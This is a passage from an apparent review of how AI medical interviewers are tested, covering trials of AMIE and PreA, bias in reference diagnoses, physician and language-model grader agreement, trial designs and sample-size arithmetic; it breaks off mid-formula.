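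The specialists' ratings of the report have another weakness, because almost any report would be more useful than one that gives only age and sex. Basu argues that this helps explain the size of the gain, and that it is more honest to describe the gain as about two points on a five-point scale than as the 113% increase in the published abstract. A paper questionnaire or a few minutes with a nurse might have done as well. The trial compared a chatbot with nothing, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from having an AI ask the questions.

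Tao and colleagues compared some of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The two largely agreed on the history in 66% of cases, on the diagnosis in 67% and on tests in 71%. They disagreed in at most 6%. In the remaining cases, about a quarter to a third, the specialist had written nothing to compare. Expert reviewers rated PreA's histories much higher than the specialists' (4.73 against 2.93 out of 5), but they included blank notes when scoring the specialists.

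Even the agreement is weak evidence that PreA was right, since the specialists had read its report before they wrote their notes. If PreA missed the speed of onset and the neurologist didn't ask about it, the report and the notes would agree on migraine. To check for this influence, Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of other patients. It did hardly better than chance, and specialists made similar numbers of diagnoses and ordered similar numbers of tests for both groups. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a specialist who accepts one wrong diagnosis in 50 would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. Basu would prefer a direct count of how often clinicians adopted, changed or rejected the chatbot's suggestions.

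### Other studies and deployments

A second Chinese trial, with some of the same researchers, tested a chatbot outside the hospital. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,113 residents of 11 provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. All of them consulted the chatbot, P&P Care, about their health, and a random half first watched short videos on how to use it. The main outcome was participants' awareness of their own health needs, which evaluators judged from the conversations. Those who had watched the videos scored 2.95, and the others scored 2.34.

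The researchers wanted to include a group with ordinary care, but the areas had too few doctors, and those doctors did not want their consultations recorded. Without that group, the trial shows that a little training helps people use a medical chatbot, but not whether the chatbot is better than seeing a doctor or doing nothing. The researchers report that all of the chatbot's replies, across 21,202 conversational turns, were safe and free of invented facts. A perfect score is surprising for a small model from 2024, and it may mean that the checks were not strict enough to find subtle errors.

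*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviews several smaller studies that measured the quality of the history more directly. In a specialist back clinic, a chatbot called Spine-GPT recorded more complete histories, as measured by an 18-item checklist, but the study was small and did not assign patients at random. In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or carers gave a history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. Physicians liked the summaries but found that details of earlier visits were missing. The summaries did not affect anyone's care, so the mistakes could do no harm. Sorin and Klang conclude that none of the clinical studies, including those of AMIE and PreA, shows that AI helps clinicians identify more accurately what is troubling the patient.

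Companies already use medical chatbots with patients, usually with clinicians involved. Brodeur and colleagues describe several examples. At Alan Health, a physician must rate every reply from the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's systems hand patients over to nurses and do not attempt diagnosis. Babylon Health's older symptom checker, which predates large language models, worked without a clinician and drew criticism over possible misdiagnoses.

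### Simulated patients in the same projects

Both Chinese teams also tested their chatbots on simulated patients before the trials, so their papers contain some of the missing evidence on whether simulations predict results with real patients.

In the simulation of P&P Care, the training videos raised health awareness by 1.25 points, compared with 0.61 in the trial. They also raised the score for how well the length of the conversation suited the user, by 1.03 points in the simulation and 0.45 in the trial. The videos helped in both settings, but the simulation overstated each benefit by a factor of more than two.

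PreA's results in simulation were much closer to its results in the trial. Reviewers rated its reports on simulated patients at 4.56 out of 5 for history, 4.67 for diagnosis and 4.23 for tests. In the trial, the ratings were 4.73, 4.49 and 4.55. But the trial ratings excluded reports that disagreed with the specialist's notes, and a reviewer can rate a report highly without knowing what the patient failed to mention. The scores were also close to the maximum in both settings, which left little room for a difference to appear.

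Neither project can show whether simulated patients would rank several chatbots correctly, because each trial used only one. Tao and colleagues used simulated patients to choose between two versions of PreA. They trained one version further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, and it learned the doctors' habits, including their omissions. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. The researchers dropped that version, so nobody knows whether it would also have done worse with real patients.

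### The people studied and the people at home

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* cites a figure of 16% for American adults who ask an AI chatbot for health advice at least once a month. That is roughly 40 million people, and their circumstances differ greatly from those of the patients in these studies.

| | Boston study | PreA trial | Someone asking a chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
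| Check for emergencies beforehand | By clinic staff | None described | None |
| Complaints | One per patient; no mental health or known pregnancy | Any in 24 specialist fields; no psychological disorders | Anything |
| Device | Computer | Phone | Often a phone |
| Help during the chat | A physician watching | Staff, for one group | Usually none |
| What happens next | Appointment within five days | Specialist the same day | Perhaps nothing |

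The Boston participants were younger than the practice's other patients. Only 39% said they were 50 or over, while people over 60 made more than half of the urgent visits during the study. Supervisors noticed that older patients took longer, because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. Just over half the participants were extremely confident about filling in medical forms, and nearly half gave themselves the highest rating for using technology. Even so, 12 of the 114 who started the chat did not finish because of technical faults or departures from the protocol, and many others needed a physician's help to start.

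Not all of this selection makes the results too favourable. People who use chatbots at home are probably younger than the patients of a primary care practice, so the Boston group may resemble them quite well in age. Participants also varied in their familiarity with chatbots. In the survey, 37% used one several times a week and 38% used one less than once a month or never. Home users with trivial complaints may also be easier to advise than patients who felt ill enough to book an urgent appointment.

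Screening out emergencies is a more serious limitation. If the woman with the kettle had phoned the Boston practice and described how her headache began, staff should have sent her to hospital, and she would never have reached AMIE. If she had called it a migraine and nobody had asked about the onset, she could have entered the study, and AMIE would have been the next chance to catch the mistake. Because no participant was sent to emergency care, AMIE's handling of emergencies among real patients remains unstudied, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. A home user has nobody to screen her first, and she may want to know whether to go to hospital.

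The PreA trial was much less selective, enrolling 92% of the 2,332 people assessed. Fifteen per cent had no more than primary schooling, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan (under $300). Since patients can go directly to a specialist, some may have arrived with an emergency that nobody had yet recognised, but the researchers did not record whether PreA identified such cases. Basu also notes that places with the fewest clinicians have the most to gain from such a tool, but warns that poorer patients could end up dealing mainly with an algorithm while richer ones still get time with a doctor.

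The *SymptomAI* study of Fitbit users comes closest to unsupervised use, but few of its participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Those few would not include anyone who never saw a doctor because the AI wrongly reassured them.

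## Deciding whether an interview was good

The right answer is often uncertain even afterwards (Premise 5), so a tester with a perfect recording of an interview still has to decide what to compare it with. The Boston study used the diagnosis doctors settled on eight weeks later, while the PreA trial used the length of the consultation and people's ratings. Several other measures are available, and they can give conflicting results for the same interview.

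### Six yardsticks and one interview

In an invented example, a 30-year-old man tells an AI interviewer that he has had a sore throat and fever for four days. The interviewer asks about his breathing, swallowing, cough and medicines, suggests bacterial tonsillitis, and advises him to see his doctor that day. The doctor reads the summary, examines his throat, agrees and prescribes amoxicillin. The interviewer never asked about allergies, but the doctor assumes it did. The man had a severe reaction to penicillin as a child but doesn't know that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.

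| Yardstick | What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | The interviewer's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis | Correct |
| Completeness | The questions asked and a checklist | 17 of 18 items |
| Summary | The summary and the transcript | Accurate |
| Disposition | The advice and the care the patient needed | Correct |
| Communication | Ratings by the patient or an observer | High |
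| Later health | What happened to the patient | Severe allergic reaction |

The checklist score looks good because the allergy question counts no more than any other. A tester could mark some items as essential, so that missing one fails the interview, but which items are essential depends on the patient. Brodeur and colleagues report that the physicians who graded AMIE's interviews in Boston judged it acceptable to omit the family history in 43 of 98 cases. Under a fixed checklist, each of those interviews would have lost a mark. An interviewer can also score well on a checklist by asking everything, however long that takes.

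Comparing the summary with the transcript catches invented or distorted facts, but an accurate summary will still be incomplete if the interview was. Finding an allergy that the interview missed, for example, requires a second history from the same patient.

Reviewers can judge disposition with or without hindsight. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study of community health workers in Rwanda, uses both approaches. Panels of three GPs first decide from the transcript alone whether the patient needed a referral. They also judge this in light of what happened over the next 5 or 14 days. Using the transcript alone avoids blaming anyone for missing an illness that nobody could have foreseen. But it would be too forgiving of an AI interviewer, because if the AI never asks how fast a headache came on, a routine appointment looks reasonable from the transcript.

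Ratings of communication depend on who gives them. In Boston, physicians rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns higher than the patients did. Heerschap and colleagues had clinicians and people without medical training rate the same output from two triage tools, and the two groups' scores were almost unrelated (correlations of 0.13 and −0.12).

One of those tools was a prompted language model, and the other added a set of rules. A developer who measured only consistency and readability would have chosen the version with rules, which gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case and produced text that a standard formula scored as easier to read. But that version was more dangerous. In a separate test on 10,030 emergency cases, it underestimated the urgency of 29.8%, compared with 13.1% for the version without rules.

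### The reference diagnosis in Boston

The three internists who chose the final diagnoses in Boston could see later test results, scans and specialists' notes, but not AMIE's output. Two of them then separately scored AMIE's list against the final diagnosis in each case, using the five-point Bond/Graber scale, and discussed any differences. A list scores 5 if it includes the actual diagnosis and 4 if it includes something very close but not exact. The study counted both as correct. One of the two scorers, Adam Rodman, was also a leader of the study and spent part of it as a visiting researcher at Google.

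The scale leaves room for judgement, since physicians could reasonably disagree about whether AMIE's "common cold" is "very close" to a recorded diagnosis of "viral bronchitis". A list also gets a 5 whether it names a haemorrhage first or seventh, so the internists recorded the position of the correct diagnosis too.

A diagnostic test, such as a scan, blood test or culture, had confirmed the final diagnosis in 46 of the 98 cases. The other 52 diagnoses were presumptive, meaning a doctor had made them without such a test. AMIE tended to be more accurate on the presumptive diagnoses, though the difference was not statistically significant. Those patients may have had simpler illnesses, or AMIE's diagnoses may have influenced the doctors'.

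The internists did not see AMIE's list, but they read notes by clinicians who had been sent it before the visit. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the material, the clinician said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Suppose AMIE suggests acid reflux for a patient whose chest discomfort comes from a strained muscle. The clinician finds this plausible and prescribes an antacid. The muscle heals by itself, but the record lists reflux as the diagnosis, so AMIE scores 5.

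Confirming diagnoses with tests only partly removes this bias, because clinicians test for conditions they suspect, and AMIE's list could affect which diagnoses they looked for. Measuring AMIE's accuracy separately for visits where the clinician had not read the material would help, but the surveys identify only 16 such visits.

The same problem affects much larger datasets. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see that list, the review treats the figure as agreement rather than unbiased accuracy.

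The other bias comes from illnesses that clear up by themselves. A patient whose cough goes away has no reason to return for a test, so the clinician's first impression becomes the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker reference standard. If the woman with the kettle had gone to bed with painkillers and her headache had faded, her recorded diagnosis would be migraine, whether or not that was right.

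Errors in the reference diagnoses can raise or lower the measured accuracy. Suppose five of the 52 presumptive diagnoses were wrong. If AMIE had made the same mistake in all five, the true score for its first choice would be 50 out of 98 (51%), not 55 (56%). If AMIE had been right in all five but marked wrong, its true score would be 60 (61%). With 98 patients, the margin due to chance is already about ten percentage points either way, so an error of this size would not change the overall conclusion. A larger study would reduce the margin due to chance but not the error in the reference.

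For many of these patients, the wrong name for a minor illness does no harm. The uncertainty matters more when a serious disease is possible, or when a developer wants to claim that an interviewer is a few points more accurate than doctors.

### How blinding changed the comparison with clinicians

The Boston graders found no significant difference between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the clinicians', but they mostly saw versions of AMIE's lists that had been cut to the length of the clinician's. This could remove the right answer, which was often somewhere below AMIE's first choice. If a clinician had written down a single diagnosis, the graders saw only AMIE's first choice. Cutting the list could also remove improbable diseases that might frighten the patient or lead to unnecessary tests, and the graders could not then mark AMIE down for including them. The comparison therefore shows how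 good the top of AMIE's list was, but not whether the full list helps or harms patients.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both sets of management plans in one template, with separate headings for tests, treatment and follow-up. They checked 270 of the rewritten outputs for changes in meaning. The template hid differences in style but could not restore decisions that clinicians had left out of their notes. Clinicians write notes for use in the clinic, whereas AMIE wrote its plans for the study, so the clinicians' plans may have looked less thorough than the care they gave. The graders still rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so no one knows how patients would have fared under them.

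### How far physicians agree

Three physicians graded each Boston case, and the study used the middle score. This prevents one unusually harsh or generous grader from deciding the result, but it hides how much the graders disagreed.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two physicians each pass 90% of interviews and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The agreement rate is high mostly because both physicians pass nearly everything. They disagree on two-thirds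 of the interviews that at least one of them fails.

Physicians often agree only moderately when they judge AI output. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged whether 50 responses showed appropriate uncertainty, and their kappa was 0.47. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, two critical care clinicians marked the triage tools on a six-point scale. They gave the same mark 67.9% of the time for one tool and 48.7% for the other, and their marks were within one point of each other 98.5% and 88.8% of the time. Their marks could therefore support a comparison between tools that differ by a point or more on average, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular interview passed.

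Discussion can produce a single score, but it doesn't show that the score is right. If two physicians start with different views on whether a patient needed hospital care and then agree, one may simply have deferred to a more senior or more confident colleague.

### Language models as graders

Grading by physicians is expensive. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports that the researchers paid clinicians $9.17 per assessment of an AI answer. Even at a tenth of that price, it estimates, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. Many studies therefore use a language model as the grader.

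A language model can rate some qualities of a simulated conversation much as clinicians do. Mansouri and colleagues had a physician and a nurse rate conversations from VeriSim, a simulator that makes patients harder to understand, for truth, realism, clinical usefulness and how well the patient showed the intended communication problems. The physician and nurse's agreement score was at least 0.80 on every quality, and a language model's ratings closely followed theirs. But all three were rating the simulation, so their agreement does not show that a model can judge whether an interviewer asked the right questions.

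Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the triage tools on the same scale as the clinicians. The average absolute correlation between its marks and theirs was only about 0.19. The correlation was higher (0.44) on whether the tool with rules had asked enough questions, though GPT-5.2 was harsher than the clinicians there by 1.63 points out of six. Both the model and the clinicians preferred the tool without rules.

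The most detailed comparison comes from Rwanda. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six local clinicians and five language models mark about 3,000 answers that clinicians and AI systems had given to health workers' questions. The graders used 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, likely harm and understanding of local conditions.

| Grader | Criteria on which its marks matched the clinicians' |
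|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |
| Best weighted combination | 5 of 11 |

*Results from Williams and colleagues. A match required the average marks to be within 0.2 points on a five-point scale, with high probability.*

Gemini was too generous on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight, so an interviewer's score could depend heavily on which model graded it. No model matched the clinicians on demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. The models gave nearly every answer a perfect mark, including some in which local clinicians saw bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that none of 49 studies of model graders had tested whether the graders were fair to different groups, so this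 weakness could easily go unnoticed elsewhere.

The models agreed with one another more than the clinicians did. The average kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The clinicians had discussed their larger disagreements until their marks were within a point, so their low kappa may partly reflect a narrow range of marks. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may miss the same things, as they did on demographic bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians.

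Longer answers also got higher marks. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher mark were 3.4 times as great from Gemini, 2.6 times from Claude and 1.2 times from the clinicians. Longer answers may be more complete, but a grader that prefers length would probably favour AMIE, whose replies to patient actors were much longer than the doctors'. The clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians, with 2.65 times the odds of a higher mark. If the Boston graders had the same preference, it would have helped the clinicians being graded whenever a grader correctly guessed who had written a plan.

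The Rwandan study was limited because it tested single answers instead of interviews and used models from 2025. But newer graders still have some of the same faults. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model graders generally agreed with specialists on which AI system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). The correlation was 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

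Models seem to grade better when they are checking for something they can find in the text. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) compares model graders with clinicians on reports about rare diseases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.39 on whether a report gave precise ages and timings, but about 0.12 on whether it was complete. Judging completeness requires knowing what the report should have included. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that model graders are also unreliable at detecting invented facts in clinical summaries.

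Physicians can reduce the difficulty by writing specific criteria for each case. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI's HealthBench used such yes-or-no criteria and its developers found GPT-4.1 as good as physicians at applying them. For the woman with the kettle, a physician could write, "Did the interviewer establish how long the pain took to reach its worst?" A model can probably answer that from the transcript. The physician still has to decide that the question matters, and nobody can write the complete list in advance for a real patient with an undiagnosed illness.

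A model grader that disagrees with clinicians is not necessarily wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that it might disagree because it is closer to the correct answer, and that there is no independent definition of correctness to decide who is right.

### Should only health outcomes count?

One response to these difficulties is to measure whether patients get better and ignore diagnoses and ratings. Patients use an AI interviewer because they want to be well, and deaths and hospital admissions are less open to dispute than a score out of five. A system that impressed every grader but left patients no healthier would have little value as a source of medical advice.

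Serious outcomes are rare among people with everyday complaints. Suppose one in 1,000 users has an emergency, and better questioning lets the interviewer recognise 90% of emergencies instead of 80%. If a third of missed emergencies cause lasting harm, the improvement prevents one case of lasting harm per 30,000 users. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a delayed cancer diagnosis, also take years to appear, and by then the developer will have replaced the system several times.

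Later care can also hide the effect of the interview. The man with tonsillitis would have recovered without a reaction if the doctor treating him had asked about allergies or prescribed a different type of antibiotic. The same interview would then count as a success when scored by outcome.

A large trial in Kenya shows how decisions can improve without a clear change in health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that used GPT-4o to check what a clinician had typed into the medical record, then displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The tool did not question patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

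Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Clinical officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and for 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or slight harm.

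The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients analysed died or were hospitalised. The researchers report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

The clinical officers also didn't always act on the tool's advice. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, experts judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate 92% of the time, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. A patient's health depended on the tool, the officer's response, and whether the patient could afford the medicine and took it.

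The better records don't prove that clinical officers made better decisions either. The officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be only in the notes. The trial found no significant difference in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Counting outcomes still required graders. The trial's definition of treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as well as deaths and emergency care. Two family physicians reviewed each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree. Counting only deaths would have avoided these judgements but left just six events to analyse.

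Outcomes are therefore most useful for detecting frequent or severe harm and for checking that better decisions improve health. For rarer events, testers have to rely on measures of the decision itself, which are only as good as the evidence linking them to health. The link is strong for sending a patient with a thunderclap headache to hospital, where doctors can look for a bleed and treat it. It is much weaker for a high empathy score or an extra checklist item.

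## Trial designs that could establish safety and benefit

AI that reads scans often goes through a silent trial before anyone relies on it. The system analyses current patients' scans, but neither the patients nor their clinicians see its output, so its mistakes cannot harm anyone. An AI that interviews patients cannot be tested this way, because it has to speak to them to get its data. Any trial of it therefore exposes patients to its questions, and a trial that could detect rare harms needs thousands of patients.

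### Why an interviewer cannot stay silent

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how this design exposed a failure in a system that reads images. At a children's hospital in Toronto, the researchers had trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On stored images, the model ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. When they ran it silently on new patients in 2020, this figure fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were not, and converting the new ones raised the figure to 85%. The researchers had also suspected the new patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney, but adjusting for both barely helped.

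The researchers could compare the model's predictions from infants' scans with the surgeons' later decisions because the model had no effect on the scans. An AI interviewer is harder to test silently because it has no answers to interpret unless it asks questions. It could listen to a doctor's consultation and form a diagnosis that nobody sees, but that would test its reasoning from the answers to the doctor's questions rather than its ability to take a history.

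*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and found no formal guidelines for running them. Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the Toronto study, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. AI systems that interview patients would need a different version of such a rule.

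The nearest equivalent is a half-silent trial, in which patients talk to the AI but their clinicians never see the result. The pilot with 31 patients or carers in a children's emergency department worked this way. The trial is only half silent because the AI's questions alert patients to what matters, and what they then tell the doctor may change their care. Someone also has to read each transcript immediately, because researchers could not ethically withhold a report of a thunderclap headache until the study ended. Sorin and Klang argue that urgent concerns should reach staff before the interview ends. A half-silent trial can therefore measure what an AI interviewer collects, but not what clinicians or patients would do with its conclusions.

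### Two interviews with the same patient

In another design, an AI and a clinician both interview each patient, in random order. Because both see the same patients with the same illnesses, the comparison reflects differences between the interviewers rather than between their patients.

The main bias is that the first interview rehearses the second. Suppose the AI would ask 90% of headache patients about onset and a clinician would ask 60% (invented figures), and that patients volunteer in the second interview anything the first one brought out. Let *a* and *c* be the shares of patients from whom the AI and the clinician learn the onset when they go first, and let *u* be the share from whom at least one of them would learn it. Whoever goes second always learns it from a share *u*. With random order, the measured difference is

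(*a* + *u*)/2 − (*c* + *u*)/2 = (*a* − *c*)/2

so a true gap of 30 points appears as 15. Random order makes the rehearsal equally helpful to both interviewers but does not remove it. If the AI were the worse interviewer, the design would hide half of its deficit, which would make it too easy to conclude that the AI is about as good as a clinician.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the first interviews, but then half the data go unused and the study becomes an ordinary trial that randomises patients. A longer gap between interviews would reduce rehearsal, but the illness might change in the meantime. The clinician must also keep any diagnosis from the patient until both interviews are over, or the patient may tell the AI what the clinician thinks.

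When the two interviewers disagree, someone still has to decide which was right. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patients and physicians described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases. They point out that the disagreement does not show whose description was more appropriate.

A crossover trial in which each clinician, rather than each patient, takes part in both conditions keeps patients from rehearsing their answers. In *Evaluation of a Medical Interview-Assistance System Using Artificial Intelligence for Resident Physicians*, trainee doctors interviewed patient actors with and without a program that puts its own questions to the patient and selects diseases relevant to the answers. Neither the doctors nor the actors could be blinded to whether the program was in use, and this design only suits an AI that assists a human interviewer.

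### Randomising patients

If researchers randomly assign each patient to only one kind of interview, no patient practices their history in one interview before giving it in another. The trial then measures the whole effect of offering the AI, including how clinicians use its report and whether patients follow its advice. The PreA trial in western China used this design.

If the same clinicians see patients from both groups, the difference between the groups can shrink. For example, a neurologist who has read ten AI reports that mention the speed of onset may start asking every patient about it. Patients also know whether they talked to a chatbot, which can affect their ratings.

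When people use the AI at home, the larger problem is that most of them drop out. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. They randomised 5,960 users of the Google Health app to one of two versions of this chatbot or to a control chatbot with minimal instructions. Only 1,656 people started, and the researchers analysed 802 of them. Among those who answered the survey, 73.8% of the chatbot's users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. Randomisation made the original groups comparable, but the people who stayed may differ between groups. The researchers also excluded 46% of control conversations and 42% of the others as empty or unrelated to health, which may add to the differences because what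 people type depends partly on the chatbot they use. The follow-up survey after 14 days covered only 95 of the 866 conversations, so the trial was unlikely to detect harm after the visit.

Keeping all 5,960 people in the analysis would preserve the benefit of randomisation but dilute any effect. If 28% of people use a chatbot and it causes four extra serious errors per 100 users, the whole group has only 1.1 extra errors per 100. A dangerous chatbot could pass a trial designed to show that it is no worse, because most people didn't use it. Researchers need to report both analyses and follow up people who never finished, through medical records if possible.

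Randomising patients to more than two groups can separate the effect of taking a history from the effect of suggesting a diagnosis. Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered such a trial in China, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*. One group has ordinary consultations, a second has an AI summary of the history, and a third has the summary plus a drafted diagnosis and plan. The researchers also record whether physicians use, edit or discard the drafts. They planned only about 50 visits per group. If physicians are normally right 80% of the time, a trial of that size would probably detect only a fall in accuracy of about 25 percentage points or more.

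### Randomising clinics

Assigning whole clinics to use the AI or not prevents clinicians from carrying habits between groups. It also measures the AI's effect as part of a service, after receptionists, nurses and doctors have adapted to it. If a scheduling problem delayed every AI report, the delay would rightly count against the AI.

The main bias comes from who takes part. Patients and staff know before they enrol whether their clinic uses the chatbot, so people who dislike chatbots may go elsewhere or decline. When there are few clinics, chance can also put the busiest, or those with the sickest patients, in the same group. Most randomised trials of clinical AI use only one site. Basu cites a review by Han, Acosta and colleagues, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, in which 63% did.

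Randomising clinicians, as the Kenyan trial of on-screen advice did, is a compromise. It needs fewer patients than randomising clinics, but colleagues in the same building may still discuss the advice with each other.

### Withdrawing supervision in steps

If a physician watches every chat, none of these designs can show whether an AI interviewer is safe without supervision. Graham and colleagues expect the need for oversight to fall as evidence accumulates. Researchers could begin with live supervision, as in Boston, then have a physician read each transcript before the patient acts on the advice, then review only a random sample and any transcripts the software flags. Comparing safety between steps would show how much the supervisor contributes to it.

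Comparing one step with the next can give biased results because the patients, the software and other factors change over time. Each step also begins only after a run of good results, and some of those runs are due to chance. Randomly choosing which chats have live supervision within each step would solve most of these problems. It would also help show whether patients behave differently when a physician is watching, as Brodeur and colleagues suspect.

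Supervisors should record the AI's advice before they correct it, so that their corrections do not count as successes for the AI. Researchers could also test the supervisors with transcripts containing planted errors, since a supervisor who misses half of the errors makes the AI's error rate look half as high as it is.

### What to compare the AI with

The right comparator is what the patients would otherwise get, and this differs between uses.

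Without an AI to prepare a history for the doctor, a patient might fill in a paper form or answer a few questions from a nurse. A form is a demanding comparator because it is cheap and presents the same questions every time, though it does not allow follow-up of an unexpected answer. If the AI does no better than a form, its conversational ability is not improving care. The PreA trial could not test whether the chatbot was better than a form because it compared the chatbot with a report that gave only age and sex.

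Without an AI system, many people would search the web for advice on how urgently they need care. In the Oxford experiment, a control group that was free to search the web matched or beat the people using language models. Bean and colleagues also found that the control group was 1.57 times as likely to identify a condition from a list of the most serious ones. The same language models might have looked helpful if they had been compared with people who had no information at all.

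Diagnosis without a clinician is harder to test because people differ in what they would do without the AI. Suppose clinicians miss a dangerous condition in 2% of patients, web searches miss it in 6% and an AI interviewer misses it in 4% (invented figures). If 30% of the AI's users would have seen a clinician and the rest would have searched the web, their average miss rate falls from 4.8% to 4%. But the miss rate doubles for those who would have seen a clinician. A trial comparing the AI only with web searches would miss this harm, and one comparing it only with clinicians would miss the benefit to the other users. Researchers therefore need to ask participants before randomisation what they would have done without the AI, and report results for each group.

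Some people would get no care without the AI. To test its effect on them, researchers could randomise people to get access either immediately or after six months. Everyone would remain free to seek care elsewhere, because it would be unethical to forbid a control group from seeing a doctor.

Tan and colleagues compared their chatbot with another chatbot built on the same model. Both had the same interface, and participants could not see the instructions, so they had no obvious way to tell which one they were using. Their ratings are therefore more trustworthy than those in the PreA trial. However, the comparison measures only the effect of the chatbot's instructions, not whether talking to either chatbot is better than doing nothing.

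### How many patients a trial needs

The calculations in this section use standard formulas, but the miss rates, margins and correlations are assumptions.

A study in which nothing goes wrong can still leave a large risk. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

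Zero events in 98 patients therefore leaves an upper bound of about 3% on the event rate. Brodeur and colleagues aimed for 100 conversations because the clinic could recruit that many and earlier studies with actors had been of similar size. They did not choose the number to rule out a particular rate of harm.

| Harm rate to exclude | Patients needed if none is harmed | Patients needed if one is harmed |
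|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

*Approximate numbers for an upper 95% bound.*

Even a good system could fail such a test. If its true harm rate were 1 in 10,000, it would have a 26% chance of harming at least one of 3,000 patients.

Researchers can run a non-inferiority trial to test whether an AI system performs worse than clinicians by more than a stated margin. Ruling out a fixed rate of harm does not make this comparison. Finding no significant difference is not enough either, because a small study can miss a large difference. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares doctors with AI systems in 120 telehealth encounters, 30 per group. The doctors scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, and the researchers' AI system scored 73%. The reported margins of error imply that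 the true gap could range from about 24 points in the doctors' favour to 2 points in the AI's.

Suppose that clinicians make a serious miss in 2% of patients, that the AI is truly just as good, and that researchers would accept a rate up to one percentage point higher. They want an 80% chance of success if the AI is as good as clinicians, and at most a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is a full point worse. The number of patients in each group is

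*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

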